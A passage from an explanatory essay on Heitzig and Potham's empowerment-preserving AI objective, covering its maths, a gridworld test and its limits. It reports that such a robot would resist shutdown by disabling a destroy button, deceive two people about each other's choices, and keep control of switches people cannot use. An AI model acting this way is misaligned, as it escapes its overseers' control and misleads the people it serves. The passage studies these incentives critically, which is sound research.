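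Using reciprocals gives more weight to people with few options. Suppose two people can each choose between two goals, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes away one person's choice, her term alone rises to 1, and nothing the robot gives the other person can bring the sum back down to 1. Heitzig and Potham compare this protection to a minimal individual right.

But this protection has a limit. With three people who each have two options, the sum is 1.5. If the robot reduces one person to a single option and gives the other two more than four each, the sum falls below 1.5, so the robot prefers the change. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) allows for stronger protection by raising each X to a power ξ. The robot then won't take away one person's last choice to give more options to others, as long as there are at most 2^ξ − 1 of them and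 each starts with two options. To protect that choice against gains to a billion people, ξ would have to be about 30.

### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small gridworld where a locked door kept a simulated person out of part of the map. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and one obstacle.

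Their other cases are calculations. The robot limits how many options it offers, because people choose badly from long menus. If a person is seven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option, the best menu has six options. A menu of twenty would give her less power, since she would usually pick the wrong one.

The robot also asks for confirmation. In the 2026 calculation, if a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and her discount rate is 0.99, asking once raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking again lowers it, because the added delay outweighs the mistakes prevented. The robot then obeys, since she would have no real choice if it never did. It also makes binding commitments about how it will respond to her instructions, so that she knows what each one does and can plan better.

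Some of the incentives are less desirable. Suppose the robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and only a robot can read most of the switches. It gives people the switches they can use and keeps the rest, because handing those over would delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more switches than the people it serves do.

The robot may also deceive people. In one case, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If each correctly predicts the other's choice, one is sure to succeed and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the robot makes each wrongly expect the other to defect, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. The sum of reciprocals falls from 10 to about 3.6, so the robot has a strong incentive to mislead them. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour.

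### Who decides which options count

Suppose the robot can unlock either a garden or a workshop for someone. If the designer's list contains ten goals that need the workshop and one that needs the garden, the workshop is worth about 3.3 bits and the garden is worth none. If the list divides the garden into ten spots and treats the workshop as one goal, the values reverse. Kelly's colours and Thorstad's Dreamland raised the same difficulty, but here the difficulty affects what people receive. A company could have its assistant count each of the company's products as a separate goal, and the assistant would then treat access to the company's shop as greatly increasing customers' power.

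Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in the 2026 paper that the choice of goals can distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. They suggest making every state of the world a possible goal, so nobody has to write a separate list of goals. But somebody still has to decide how finely the robot's model divides the world into states.

They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to hold them, and updating the weights as the robot learns. This would stop the robot from collecting options nobody cares about. It would also bring back fully updated deference, because a robot that became certain of someone's goal would protect only that person's ability to achieve it. How close the robot came to this would depend on how quickly it learned and forgot.

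People could choose the list themselves, as the owner does when she tells the robot which features it may change. This seems better than leaving the choice to the designer, at least for options that affect only one person. When one neighbour wants to be able to play music at night and another wants to be able to sleep, they also need a fair way to settle whose option counts. Heitzig and Potham's formula balances how much power people have, but someone must first decide what to count.

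### When people want to close an option

People sometimes want fewer options. A gambler may ask a casino to ban him, and someone may want to delete an account so that nobody, including herself, can restore it. Either action counts as a loss under an objective that rewards keeping options open.

Heitzig and Potham give the example of a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. Suppose she can otherwise achieve 100 goals and the robot's discount rate is 0.99. The robot will then give her the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is less than about one in a million. Many people would approve of withholding the pill, but the formula applies the same reasoning to any irreversible choice that leaves someone with much less power.

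This includes the choice to get rid of the robot. In another calculation, the person can achieve 100 goals with the robot's help, and at each step there is a 1% chance that she will pause it and a 1% chance that she will destroy it. The robot keeps the pause button working unless she could achieve only about one goal alone, but it disables the destroy button however many she could achieve alone. If the chance of her pressing the destroy button falls to 0.1%, the robot leaves it working if she could achieve at least about 92 goals alone.

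In the off-switch game, the robot treats a person's press of the off switch as evidence that stopping is better for her. Heitzig and Potham's robot draws no conclusions about a person's actual goals. This keeps it from becoming too sure of what she wants, but it also means the robot can't learn from the press that she is better off without it.

Designers could instead penalise the robot only for options it closes itself, not for those people close. That would avoid the kind of interference seen in the simulated sushi restaurant, but the robot would have no reason to check whether someone had pressed the wrong button. Asking for confirmation and then obeying would guard against slips while leaving the decision with the person. This seems right for deleting an account or destroying the robot, but it may not be enough for the coma pill. Someone in a temporary crisis could confirm the request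 several times, and a longer wait would give her time to change her mind.
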